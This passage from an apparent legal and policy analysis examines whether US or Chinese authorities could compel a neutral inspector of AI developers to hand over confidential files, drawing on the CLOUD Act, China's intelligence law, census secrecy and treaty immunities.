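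On this reasoning, American officials might tolerate a Chinese inspector who reads a summary of test results in a developer's office, but would be far less likely to tolerate one who installs monitoring software on the developer's servers.

### The European test

European judges have also rejected arrangements because of a foreign state's legal powers, but they looked mainly at whether the law limited those powers and gave people a remedy. EU law lets companies send personal data freely to another country only if the data will have essentially equivalent protection there. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems's challenges to Facebook's transfers to the United States led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down two transatlantic agreements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. Both failed because American surveillance did not meet EU standards on privacy and redress, according to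 JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*.

In the 2020 judgment, known as Schrems II, the court objected that Section 702 did not limit collection to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans could not enforce their rights against the US authorities in court. Schrems didn't have to prove that an agency had read his own messages. The argument from exposure doesn't require such proof either, but in Schrems II nobody doubted that the agencies were using Section 702 on a large scale, so the judgment is poor support for rejecting an attestor over a power that may never have been used.

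The European Commission approved a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It relies on a new American body, the Data Protection Review Court, to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval, and lost on 3 September 2025. According to the American law firm King & Spalding, the judges relied partly on the review court's power to review surveillance after it has happened. Latombe appealed on 31 October, asking the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision (notice on EUR-Lex). The appeal was still pending in January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

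Section 702's lapse in June 2026 is one such change, but it does not end the framework. The General Court said that the Commission may suspend, amend or repeal its approval if American law changes, according to Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*. The loss of an American surveillance power would give the Commission little reason to do so. The review court rests on an executive order and Justice Department rules, so it did not expire with Section 702. Latombe's appeal probably won't depend on the lapse either, because it concerns whether the approval was lawful in 2023. The Commission's next evaluation is due in 2027 (Euronews (2025)). By then collection under the old directives should have ended, unless Congress has passed a replacement that gives privacy campaigners a new law to challenge.

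The European test distinguishes between attestors better than asking only whether they are legally exposed. The Beijing institute would do badly, since no independent judge reviews an intelligence officer's demand. The US nonprofit would do better, but mostly because of protections that don't help the Chinese developer. An engineer in Hangzhou can't take a complaint to the review court as Europeans can, because the United States has not designated China as a qualifying country. The court also deals with personal data, so it would not protect the developer's training methods.

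### China's objections, and what the intelligence law cost

The Chinese government rejects legal exposure as a reason for other countries to restrict Chinese companies. Its foreign ministry has called bans on them unjustified, discriminatory and lacking evidence, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024). Experts quoted in the state-run China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) said the American restrictions had largely depended on ownership and geopolitics.

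Chinese officials make a similar argument against the United States. In 2020 China proposed a Global Data Security Initiative, under which states would need another country's permission before using companies to obtain data located there. American authorities do this without permission under the CLOUD Act. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused American agencies of inventing a Chinese hacking campaign, Volt Typhoon, to help get Section 702 renewed. That accusation is implausible, since several of America's allies also attributed the campaign to China, but the complaint about data stored abroad is correct about American law.

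An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the National Intelligence Law has hurt the companies it was supposed to enlist. It lists Australia's 2018 ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment in 5G networks, Sweden's similar ban in 2020, India's ban on TikTok the same year, and Switzerland's closure of a Chinese-owned hotel beside an airbase in 2023. The piece concedes that Chinese espionage would have attracted scrutiny even without the law. Its list can't show how many of these decisions the law caused, and India banned TikTok just after a deadly border clash with China.

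The law has made reassurance harder, though. Huawei offered "no-spy" agreements to countries that had banned its equipment, but it could hardly promise to refuse a demand that Chinese law required it to obey. The Beijing institute would have the same trouble reassuring American clients even if no officer ever visited. The opinion piece goes too far in recommending that governments treat every Chinese citizen and company as a potential intelligence collector. That policy would rule out any attestor with Chinese inspectors, including the jointly staffed treaty body, and no Chinese developer is likely to admit an attestor without them.

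### Who could pass a strict test?

If any legal exposure disqualified an attestor, almost none would qualify, because each has offices, staff and suppliers in some country, and nearly every country can compel people to produce records. The same standard would rule out the cloud hosts, auditors and law firms that developers already trust with secrets.

Someone who favours a strict test could narrow it by counting only exposure to the rival's government. A Chinese developer probably worries much less about the police in Brazil than about the FBI. Under the narrower test, the US nonprofit would be unacceptable to the Chinese developer and the Beijing institute to the American one, but a body in a third country might pass. This version still treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a test summary the same as an even chance of losing the model weights.

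A developer could instead compare the expected loss from disclosure with the benefit of a verified agreement. If *p* is the chance of disclosure to the rival's government, *L* the resulting loss and *B* the benefit, the attestor is worth using when *p* × *L* is less than *B*, which means *p* must be below *B* ÷ *L*.

Suppose the American developer values a verified agreement with its Chinese rival at $50 million. These figures are invented, but they show how much the contents of the file matter:

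| What the attestor holds | Loss if disclosed | Highest acceptable chance of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict and a short summary | $5 million | Any |
| Test results, training logs and security findings | $500 million | 10% |
| The same material plus model weights | $10 billion | 0.5% |

Nobody can precisely estimate the chance of disclosure for the Beijing institute, but an estimate below 0.5% wouldn't be credible. Legal exposure is therefore enough to reject the institute for a file with weights, even without proof of past demands. It isn't enough for a bare verdict, because the agreement would be worth having even if disclosure were certain. For the file in the middle row, legal exposure alone doesn't settle the question, and the American developer has to judge how often Chinese agencies would use their powers.

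A government is more likely to demand a file that is valuable to it, so adding model weights to the file raises both *p* and *L*. Holding several developers' secrets together has a similar effect. The calculation also measures the loss in money. A company might accept that, but a government that regards model weights as a matter of national security may forbid its developers to take even a very small risk with them.

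## Does moving the attestor abroad put it out of reach?

Moving abroad protects an attestor only as far as it removes links a government could use. SWIFT's centre in Switzerland kept European payment messages out of reach of American subpoenas until the EU agreed to supply them. Kaspersky had servers in Zurich, but its developers in Russia were still a link the Russian government could use. The Swiss foundation has no office in the United States or China, so officials from those countries can't search its premises. But it rents storage from an American company, and its inspectors have to work with one developer in California and another in Hangzhou.

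### When can a US court give orders to a foreign body?

A US court can give the foundation orders only if it has personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over that particular person or organisation. The Dutch cyber security agency asked the American law firm Greenberg Traurig how European organisations could avoid being subject to the CLOUD Act. The firm's answer, *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities* (Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen, 2022), depends largely on personal jurisdiction, and distinguishes two kinds.

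General jurisdiction lets a court hear any claim against an organisation that is in effect at home in the United States. In *Perkins v. Benguet* (1952), the Supreme Court allowed a case in Ohio against a Philippine mining company because its president was running it from the state, where he kept its files and bank accounts and held directors' meetings. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the Court refused to let California judges hear claims about the German carmaker's conduct in Argentina, although a subsidiary sold its cars in California. The foundation should be safe from general jurisdiction as long as its managers stay in Geneva. A New York bank account would count against it, but probably wouldn't be decisive.

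Specific jurisdiction covers only disputes connected with the organisation's activities in the United States. Courts ask whether the claim relates to those activities, whether the organisation deliberately sought business there, and whether making it appear in court would be reasonable. The threshold can be low. In 2018 a federal appeals court let the American company Plixer sue Scrutinizer, a German software company with no American office or advertising, though the judges said it was a close call. Scrutinizer took payment only in euros, but its English website was open to Americans, and 156 American customers had brought in just under $200,000 over about three years.

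Ramos and colleagues conclude that a European body that wants to avoid the CLOUD Act completely should not sell anything to American customers. A software company can do this by blocking American visitors, but an attestor can hardly turn away the American developer it exists to inspect. If that developer sued over a leak, a US court would very probably have jurisdiction over the foundation.

Prosecutors in the chip case would have a harder time getting the Chinese developer's training logs. The foundation collected the logs in Hangzhou, so it could argue that they have nothing to do with its work in California. Prosecutors could reply that both inspections serve one agreement and that the American developer relies on both verdicts. In the Marc Rich case of 1983, the court found jurisdiction over the Swiss trader because there was a reasonable probability that the trader itself had broken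 American tax law, but nobody would suspect the foundation of smuggling chips. No American court is known to have ruled on a neutral inspector, so either side could win.

The foundation is probably not a provider under the CLOUD Act, but the same rules on jurisdiction apply to an ordinary subpoena.

If the foundation ignored an order, the court could fine it, though Ramos and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect the money from a body with no American presence. The US government could ask Swiss authorities for help, or wait until the foundation had something in the United States to seize. In a 2025 legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry, the University of Cologne also found it hard to imagine penalties under Section 702 against a company with no American ties. But the foundation's inspectors have to visit California, so it could safely defy a US court only if it stopped inspecting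 the American developer.

### Parents, subsidiaries and branches

A US court with jurisdiction over an American company can order it to produce files that an affiliate holds abroad if the company controls those files. Depending on the court, control means either the legal right to obtain the files or the practical ability to do so.

A parent company usually passes both tests, because it can choose its subsidiary's managers and tell them what to send. The Universität zu Köln opinion cites a 1959 ruling on a New York bank, in which an appeals court held that any officer who could have a branch's records sent to head office for company business could also have them sent for the government. The opinion infers that US courts could make an American parent obtain files from its German subsidiary. Ramos and colleagues agree, and rule out an American parent for the attestor in every case.

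Swiss officials are less categorical. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's report *Rechtlicher Rahmen für die Nutzung von Public-Cloud-Diensten in der Bundesverwaltung* (Bundeskanzlei, 2025) says that European subsidiaries of foreign companies are not directly, or not necessarily, subject to such rules. Slides from Switzerland's data protection commissioner (EDÖB, 2025) list "possession, custody or control" among the vague terms on which assessments differ. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because a court can order the American parent to act without directly binding the Swiss subsidiary. The parent would face the penalty and could dismiss managers who refused to help.

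An American subsidiary, such as a San Francisco company that raises money for the foundation, is less dangerous because a subsidiary normally has no legal right to its parent's files. Ramos and colleagues would accept one as long as it had no possession, custody or control of the data. But a court that looked only at the practical ability to get the inspection files might find that the subsidiary controlled them if its staff could log in to them.

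A branch is riskier because it is part of the same legal entity as the head office. Both opinions suggest that a branch can give US courts authority over the whole organisation. The law is less settled than that, because an appeals court held in 2014 that Bank of China's New York branches did not make the bank "at home" there. Prosecutors could still serve a subpoena on the branch and question its staff.

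### The American storage company

The foundation's most obvious weakness is the American company that stores its files in Zurich. On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French agreement. PPC Land reported that he could not. ActuIA quotes the testimony as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". The question concerned data from the body that buys for French schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

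Carniaux was describing what the law could require and did not say that Microsoft had handed anything over. In May 2026 Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, testified under oath that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Number of CLOUD Act requests* (Jongen, Ramos and van Wengen, 2022) reports that Microsoft received about 45,000 requests from American law enforcement between March 2018 and mid-2022, and disclosed content from business customers outside the United States 12 times. Amazon reported no comparable disclosures from July 2020 onward, and IBM had refused the only request it reported.

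Jongen and colleagues judged the risk low, which seems fair for an ordinary business. But these figures cover law enforcement, not the intelligence agencies.

The storage company would have few grounds to resist a warrant. Switzerland has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, so the company could only ask the judge to weigh Swiss interests, and the judge would have wide discretion, according to the Swiss data law site datenrecht. In a 1968 case described in the Universität zu Köln opinion, a court made an American bank produce records from Germany partly because the bank risked civil claims there but not punishment. The foundation's confidentiality agreements would also give developers only civil claims.

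Two French cloud services show how a customer can keep American technology while reducing American control. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology on systems physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Microsoft owns no share of Bleu and has no operational control over it. Thales runs S3NS with Google's technology, and Google has an observer's seat but no vote or veto. These descriptions come from Microsoft and Google executives, though they were testifying under oath at the same 2026 hearing.

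The foundation would also have to check less visible suppliers. Ramos and colleagues give the example of Cisco, an American company whose routers might let it see a cloud provider's customer data. The foundation could instead stay with its storage company and keep the encryption keys itself. An opinion published by the canton of Bern sets this condition for public bodies that use American clouds.

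### American staff, and anyone who travels

Ramos and colleagues advise European organisations not to employ US nationals who have access to relevant data. In theory, they write, US authorities can't use an American employee to get data from an organisation outside their jurisdiction, but in practice they most likely can. Out-Law's *Dutch memo addresses US CLOUD Act reach in Europe* called the advice controversial.

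Section 1783 of Title 28 lets a court subpoena a US national or resident who is abroad. An American inspector in Geneva who refused would risk a fine of up to $100,000 and the seizure of property in the United States. Files saved on the inspector's computer would probably count as in the inspector's possession. The government would have a weaker case for files the inspector could only open remotely, but a frightened inspector might not know the difference. A gag order could stop the inspector from telling the foundation, which would otherwise object.

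The memo adds that employees may simply agree when officials ask, and cites research in which more than 90% of people consented to intrusive electronic searches. But the researchers asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones for an experimenter, which is a much smaller request than the FBI asking for an employer's files.

Foreign staff come within a government's reach when they enter its territory. In January 1976 American agents served a grand jury subpoena at Miami airport on Anthony Field, a Canadian who ran a bank in the Cayman Islands. Field refused to answer the grand jury's questions, and an appeals court upheld the contempt finding against him, although answering would have been a crime under Cayman law. A Swiss inspector travelling to California could receive a subpoena the same way, and border officers can search a traveller's laptop without a warrant.

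### Does China's intelligence law reach Geneva?

A Chinese parent company would be as great a problem as an American one. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, concludes that the law could bind every company in a Chinese group, including subsidiaries abroad. Article 7 of the law has no territorial limit, whereas the Cybersecurity Law expressly applies within China. International law also lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, and the firm reasons that a company takes its nationality from its headquarters. Even if the law didn't bind a foreign subsidiary directly, the Chinese parent could replace the subsidiary's managers with people who would cooperate.

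The same reasoning applies to a body with its headquarters elsewhere. If the foundation opened an office in Shanghai, the law would bind that office but not the head office in Geneva. The Shanghai managers would have no power to give the head office orders, and they should not be able to open its files either.

Chinese citizens who work in Geneva may be less protected, because Mannheimer Swartling reads Article 7 as covering Chinese citizens wherever they live. Zhong Lun took the opposite view in an opinion that Huawei commissioned. Neither opinion settles the matter. Mannheimer Swartling read an English translation literally and did not try to interpret the law as a Chinese lawyer would. The fact that a law doesn't mention territory is also weak evidence that it applies everywhere.

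Whether Article 7 applies abroad doesn't determine how much pressure China can put on an inspector there. Suppose a Chinese official phones a Chinese inspector in Geneva and asks for the American developer's file. Even if Article 7 applies, Chinese officers can't lawfully detain the inspector or search a flat in Switzerland, and Mannheimer Swartling notes that helping them could break local law. But officers could visit the inspector's parents in China or threaten a brother's job there.

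Chinese agencies could also use family to pressure a colleague who has become Swiss and no longer has any duty under Article 7, but whose parents still live in Hangzhou. A Chinese citizen with no close relatives or property in China might have the duty but face very little pressure. So nationality is a poor guide to which staff are vulnerable. Outsiders don't know how often Chinese agencies use families to obtain business secrets.

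An inspector who enters China is exposed to both Chinese law and government pressure. Officers there can question visitors of any nationality and examine what they carry, and the revised Counter-Espionage Law lets the authorities stop espionage suspects from leaving. The foundation has to visit the Chinese developer, so its inspectors should bring no information about the American developer with them.

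Switzerland, like any host state, can compel disclosure, and it can use some of its powers at another country's request. In the EU, a 2023 regulation on electronic evidence allows authorities in one member state to order a cloud provider to produce data wherever it is stored. Moving the attestor therefore exchanges one government's powers for another's, which helps only if both developers fear the new government less.

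### Which links to cut, and what it would cost

Computing is expensive to replace, though some kinds are less so than others. The French gendarmerie began moving to free software in the 2000s, and fewer than 2% of its workstations still have Microsoft Office, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. The foundation could probably do the same for email and documents. Replacing the computing power for testing large models would be harder, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European cloud market.

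Excluding Americans and Chinese from the staff would be worse, because the foundation would lose many of the people who best understand the developers' systems and languages. It could instead let American inspectors see only the American developer's file, and Chinese inspectors only the Chinese developer's. A government that pressured its own citizen would then mostly get material it could already demand from the developer. But each developer might suspect the other's inspectors of being too lenient with a company from their own country, so staff from third countries would have to check the work, and they would see both files.

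| Link | How to cut it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| American or Chinese parent | Keep ownership and board appointments elsewhere | Fewer sources of money |
| Office in either country | Work from Geneva; keep any subsidiary out of the files | Slower inspections and no local staff |
| American cloud and email | Use European-controlled services or its own servers | More technical staff and less computing power for tests |
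| Suppliers with remote access | Disconnect the systems that hold files | Slower repairs and updates |
| US bank accounts | Have developers pay into a Swiss account | Small |
| American staff | Keep them away from the Chinese developer's file | Smaller teams and duplicated work |
| Chinese staff, and others with family in China | Keep them away from the American developer's file | The same, plus fewer Chinese speakers to check for leaks or errors |
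| Files carried on journeys | Travel with empty laptops | Inspectors can't compare cases on site |
| Work with the developers themselves | Stop inspecting in California and Hangzhou | No access to developers, and so no attestor |

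## Can a statute or a treaty shield an attestor?

An attestor can't cut every link to the two countries whose developers it inspects, so it might seek a law that stops officials from demanding its files. The United States already protects census answers and a few other kinds of record this way. International inspectorates rely on immunity, which shields their files and staff from ordinary courts and police.

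### American laws that protect records

Section 9 of the Census Act forbids Commerce Department staff to use census answers for anything except statistics or to show outsiders an individual return. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to give local governments even the Census Bureau's address lists. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) covers data that any federal agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistics. Under the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection*, an employee or agent who wilfully discloses such data faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

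Intelligence agencies have to respect these limits, at least on the executive branch's own reading of the Census Act. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010) concluded that the Patriot Act could not force the Commerce Department to release census answers to national security officers. Section 215 allowed orders for "any tangible things", which could literally include census forms. But Congress had not clearly stated that it meant to override census secrecy, although the same Act expressly lifted the secrecy of some education records. The FBI agreed, but the Justice Department's own National Security Division did not.

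The opinion did not address surveillance or third parties' copies of census information. The government released it only after the EFF won a four-year lawsuit. In 2018 a former Justice Department official suggested in an email that the question might "come up later for renewed debate", according to WGBH's *Confidentiality of Responses to U.S. Census May Come Up for Renewed Debate* (2018).

In 1961 the Supreme Court let regulators obtain copies of census returns that the St. Regis Paper Company had kept in its own files. Congress reversed the result the next year (Anderson and Seltzer 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*). An attestor's legal shield would also need to cover copies of developers' secrets on its cloud host's servers.

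The US nonprofit can't use either law. CIPSEA lets a statistical agency appoint outside agents, but only for statistical work, which describes groups without identifying their members. Attestation doesn't qualify, because an attestor has to pass or fail a named developer.

Another statute, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024), protects information that companies volunteer to the government about the security of critical infrastructure. It exempts the information from freedom of information requests and restricts its use in civil lawsuits without the company's consent, but officials may still use it to investigate and prosecute crimes. The statute also covers only information given to a federal agency, so it would not help a Chinese developer that wants to keep its logs from the US government. The confidentiality clause in the Defense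 Production Act has the same drawback.

Medical research offers a better model. Federal law makes sensitive information that could identify research participants "immune from the legal process" when the researchers hold a certificate of confidentiality. Private universities can hold these certificates, and the information never has to pass through a government agency. Congress could give AI attestors the same protection, though it would probably hesitate to protect a Chinese developer's logs from a chip-smuggling investigation. Congress would also have to state whether "legal process" included secret surveillance orders.

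### What happened to census secrecy in 1942

Congress can repeal a statutory shield whenever it has the votes. In autumn 1939, FBI officials proposed opening individual census returns to the intelligence agencies. The census director, William Lane Austin, organised opposition, and President Roosevelt agreed to drop the bill. According to Anderson and Seltzer, the administration forced Austin to retire in early 1941, and the new director, J.C. Capt, revived the proposal within days of his confirmation. A suspicious House committee delayed the new bill until the United States entered the war.

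Congress then put a similar provision into the Second War Powers Act of March 1942. Section 1402, reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Second War Powers Act*, let the commerce secretary give other agencies any record "now or hereafter in the possession of" the department for use in the war. The word "now" removed protection from answers that people and companies had already given under a promise of secrecy.

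Agencies started using the provision almost immediately. Anderson and Seltzer found evidence of at least 31 requests in the first 96 days after Roosevelt issued the rules for making them. The War Production Board made 26 of these. The disclosures of business data they could document included mailing lists and production figures for individual plants. Most were for planning and procurement, and companies seem to have accepted them.

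Japanese Americans suffered far more from the Census Bureau's cooperation. The bureau supplied block-by-block data showing where they lived in California and six other states, which helped officials round them up for internment. In August 1943 the treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The bureau delivered them within seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. Whether the Secret Service then watched anyone on the list was unclear.

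The 1943 disclosure was lawful, but the bureau denied for decades that it had released names. Anderson and Seltzer found proof of the disclosure in the Commerce Department's correspondence because the bureau had no record of it. Congress restored census secrecy in 1947.

An American developer's files would be just as vulnerable to a change in the law. If Congress protected attestors in 2027 and a crisis over AI broke out in 2029, a new statute could let the government demand everything they had collected in between. Still, Congress would have to pass that statute publicly, which would give developers more warning than a gag order does.

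### Does China have a comparable shield?

China's Statistics Law has a rule much like the American one. Officials may not disclose data that identifies an individual respondent, or use it for anything except statistics. But the law covers government surveys, so the Beijing institute couldn't rely on it.

A statistics office probably also couldn't use the rule to refuse state security officers. The National Intelligence Law contains no exemption for statistical records. If two Chinese statutes conflict and the usual rules of priority don't settle the matter, the legislature's Standing Committee, not a court, decides which one applies. There is no well-known case of a statistics office refusing an intelligence agency.

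Governments usually protect lawyers' confidences more strongly than business records. In China, defence lawyers may keep their clients' secrets, but they must report clients who are preparing or committing crimes that endanger national security. A legislature that makes this exception for lawyers seems unlikely to give AI inspectors stronger protection, although it could, and a treaty would give it a reason to.

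### How immunity protects a body's files

China and the United States have both joined the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which gives the UN three protections that the treaty body would want:

- **Immunity from legal process.** Courts can't sue, subpoena or fine the UN unless it waives its immunity. In the chip case, the treaty body could decline a subpoena for the Chinese developer's training logs.
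- **Inviolable archives.** Officials may not search or seize documents "belonging to it or held by it", wherever they are. The second phrase matters because the logs would still belong to the developer.
- **Staff immunity.** Courts can't make staff answer for what they said or did in their official work. Prosecutors therefore couldn't force an inspector to describe the logs from memory.

These protections keep governments out of a body's files, but they don't stop the body from sharing the contents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has separate rules that limit sharing. Its standard safeguards agreement, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), requires it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may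 not pass what it learns to any state, except for specific information that its Board of Governors needs. The United States and China both sit on that board, so they can still receive that information.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. Inspectors may request only the information they need, and staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. The director-general can waive a staff member's immunity after a serious breach so that national prosecutors can bring charges, but the organisation isn't liable for leaks by its staff. Congress partly filled this gap by letting American companies sue the US government for certain losses that the inspectors cause. An American AI developer might reasonably ask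 for the same right, since the treaty body's immunity would otherwise leave it with nobody to sue.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the strongest protection against testifying. In 1999, prosecutors at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wanted evidence from a former ICRC interpreter who was willing to give it, but the judges refused to hear the witness. They reasoned that warring parties let the ICRC visit prisoners because they trust it not to reveal what it sees, and that international law therefore lets it keep its information secret. The International Criminal Court later wrote a similar privilege into its rules. An attestor could make the same argument about developers, but it lacks the ICRC's treaty mandate and long record, so it couldn't expect judges to create the privilege for it.

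The ICRC is also a private association under Swiss law, yet it has immunities in Switzerland under an agreement with the Swiss government, and the United States has granted it immunities too. The Swiss foundation could seek similar arrangements with each country without waiting for the United States and China to create an international body.

### Who can take immunity away?

In the United States, the president can withdraw many immunities without asking Congress. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets the president grant immunities to an organisation by executive order, and later limit or revoke them. In 1983 President Reagan gave Interpol, the international police organisation, some immunities but did not protect its archives or exempt it from searches. President Obama added both protections in 2009. A developer relying on the 1945 Act would have to trust every future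 president not to limit or revoke the attestor's immunities.

The Act also protects less than the UN convention does. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that organisations covered by the Act have only the immunity that foreign governments have, which generally doesn't cover lawsuits over commercial activity. If the treaty body charged developers for inspections, a developer might be able to sue it over those inspections.

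A treaty is harder to undo than a statute, but American courts will apply a later statute that conflicts with a treaty if Congress has made its intention clear. In 1988 a federal judge refused to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN under a new anti-terrorism law, because Congress had not clearly stated that it meant to override the UN's headquarters agreement. As in the census opinion, the protection survived because Congress had been vague, and Congress could easily be explicit next time.

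China has no general statute like the 1945 Act, and grants immunities mainly through treaties and agreements with individual organisations. For example, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has its headquarters in Beijing, and its archives are inviolable. The legislature's Standing Committee can approve China's withdrawal from a major treaty, and foreign organisations would have no independent court to hear a challenge to a breach. China also joined the UN convention with a reservation that keeps disputes over it out of the International Court of Justice unless China agrees. If state security officers searched the treaty body's Beijing office, the body's main remedy would be a diplomatic protest.

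### Spying, sanctions and pressure on staff

Immunity gives officials a legal reason not to demand a file, but they may have other ways to get it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq had agreed to respect UNSCOM's immunities. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and much of its equipment, because it had few resources of its own.

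In early 1999 American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American intelligence had used this arrangement to spy on Iraq's military for about three years. Technicians had hidden antennas in the relay equipment for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, apparently without telling UNSCOM's leaders. UNSCOM had separately agreed to some eavesdropping to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, so the line between inspection and espionage was already unclear. Iraq, which had long accused the inspectors of spying, never let UNSCOM return after the American and British bombing of December 1998. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

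UNSCOM's immunities did not help here because nobody served it with an order. The treaty body would run the same risk if it borrowed engineers from the two governments or used monitoring equipment that one of them had built. Legal immunity does not stop hackers either. In January 2022 the ICRC revealed that hackers had accessed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, although no court could have ordered it to hand that data over.

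A former employee can also defeat immunity by cooperating with a government. In 2005 Robert Parton, who had resigned from the UN's inquiry into the Iraq oil-for-food programme, gave documents to a congressional committee that had subpoenaed them. The UN then persuaded a federal judge to temporarily bar him from giving more to other committees, but the first committee had already read what he gave it.

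A state can ignore an inspector's immunity if the inspector is one of its own citizens. In the 1980s Romania stopped Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian writing a report for the UN, from travelling to present it, and disputed that UN experts have immunity against their own country. The International Court of Justice advised in 1989 that experts like Mazilu do. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of Interpol, during a visit home, and later imprisoned Meng for bribery. Official immunity would not normally cover taking bribes, so China may not have broken any rule. But Chinese inspectors at the treaty body would notice that a senior international post had not protected Meng from detention.

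The United States and China are not members of the International Criminal Court, so the court's founding treaty does not oblige either to recognise its immunities. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. By the end of the year his administration had sanctioned 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors.

The sanctions froze the officials' American assets and forbade Americans to provide them with services, but did not order anyone to hand over a case file. Banks and technology companies therefore had to decide whom they could still serve. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft maintained that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

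An attestor whose verdict angered the US government could lose its email, bank accounts or cloud storage in the same way, even if every court respected its archives. China could instead cut the attestor off from developers, much as it cut off the chip analysts at TechInsights.

### What a US-China treaty would have to include

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of an agreement to do so. The draft would ban the largest training runs and create a Coalition Technical Body to monitor smaller ones. The United States and China would control this body through a council on which each had a veto.

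Several of its provisions would protect a developer. Staff could see training code and data only under supervision, with a log of who had looked at what. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of the training facility. The technical body would have to protect commercial and state secrets, and no government could access a model trained in another country without the owner's permission.

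Article X undoes much of this protection. It requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and the body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. The rule on access to models would probably still protect the weights, which the technical body could request during training. But China would receive the American developer's training records and test results without sending an officer to demand them. American prosecutors in the chip case might not need a subpoena either, because no clause in the draft prevents a government from using this information in a criminal case.

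This is deliberate, since Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on reaching their own conclusions, and accept that verification might leak sensitive information. That is reasonable if neither government would sign otherwise. But a body that passes on its evidence is not an attestor. To accept an attestor, each government would have to trust a verdict on its rival without seeing the evidence, whereas arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly let each side do its own checking.

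The draft also has no articles on immunity, archives or the legal status of staff. It leaves many details to later annexes, but these protections belong in the main text because they would have to bind courts and police in both countries.

| Danger | MIRI's draft | What an attestor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sharing with governments | All information goes to both | Only the verdict goes to governments, which may use it only to enforce the agreement |
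| Subpoenas and intelligence requests | No provision | Immunity that expressly overrides each country's surveillance, intelligence and secrecy laws |
| Copies held by a cloud host | No provision | Inviolable archives, whoever stores them |
| Pressure on inspectors | Inspectors represent the two governments | Inspectors work only for the attestor, with immunity against their own country that continues after they leave |
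| Spying | Cyber and signals monitoring allowed, within international law | A ban on targeting the attestor's staff, systems and suppliers |
| Sanctions and export controls | No provision for the body itself | Standing permission for suppliers to serve it and for developers to show it controlled technology |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | Return or destruction of files before withdrawal takes effect, and immunity that outlasts the treaty |

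Each country would then have to change its own law. Congress could pass a statute that protects the attestor "notwithstanding any other provision of law", the kind of wording the Office of Legal Counsel looked for in the census dispute. China's legislature could exempt the attestor by name from the National Intelligence Law, so that a Chinese inspector could lawfully refuse an officer's request.

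The ban on spying would be the hardest provision to enforce, because a government that broke it would try to hide it. The rule against demanding files would be somewhat easier to enforce if the treaty also cancelled every gag order that applied to the attestor. Staff could then report a demand at once, and the other government could suspend inspections before any more files were at risk.

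## Can an attestor arrange to have little to hand over?

Signal, an American encrypted messaging service, stores so little user data that it has almost none to give US grand juries. In 2016 a grand jury in Virginia demanded account information for two phone numbers. The ACLU's *Open Whisper Documents* (2016), a reply sent on Signal's behalf, says that one number had no account. For the other, according to Signal's *Government Requests*, Signal could produce only the time the user registered and the date of the last connection.

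The answer has hardly changed since. In March 2026, Signal (2026) published a subpoena that named 37 phone numbers. Seven had no account, Signal held nothing on another 24 for the period in question, and it gave creation and connection times for the remaining six. A gag order had kept Signal from revealing the demand until the ACLU got the order loosened. On 5 October, prosecutors in Washington asked about four more numbers. Only one had an account, and Signal supplied its creation and connection times, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), a report by the news site anoni.net.

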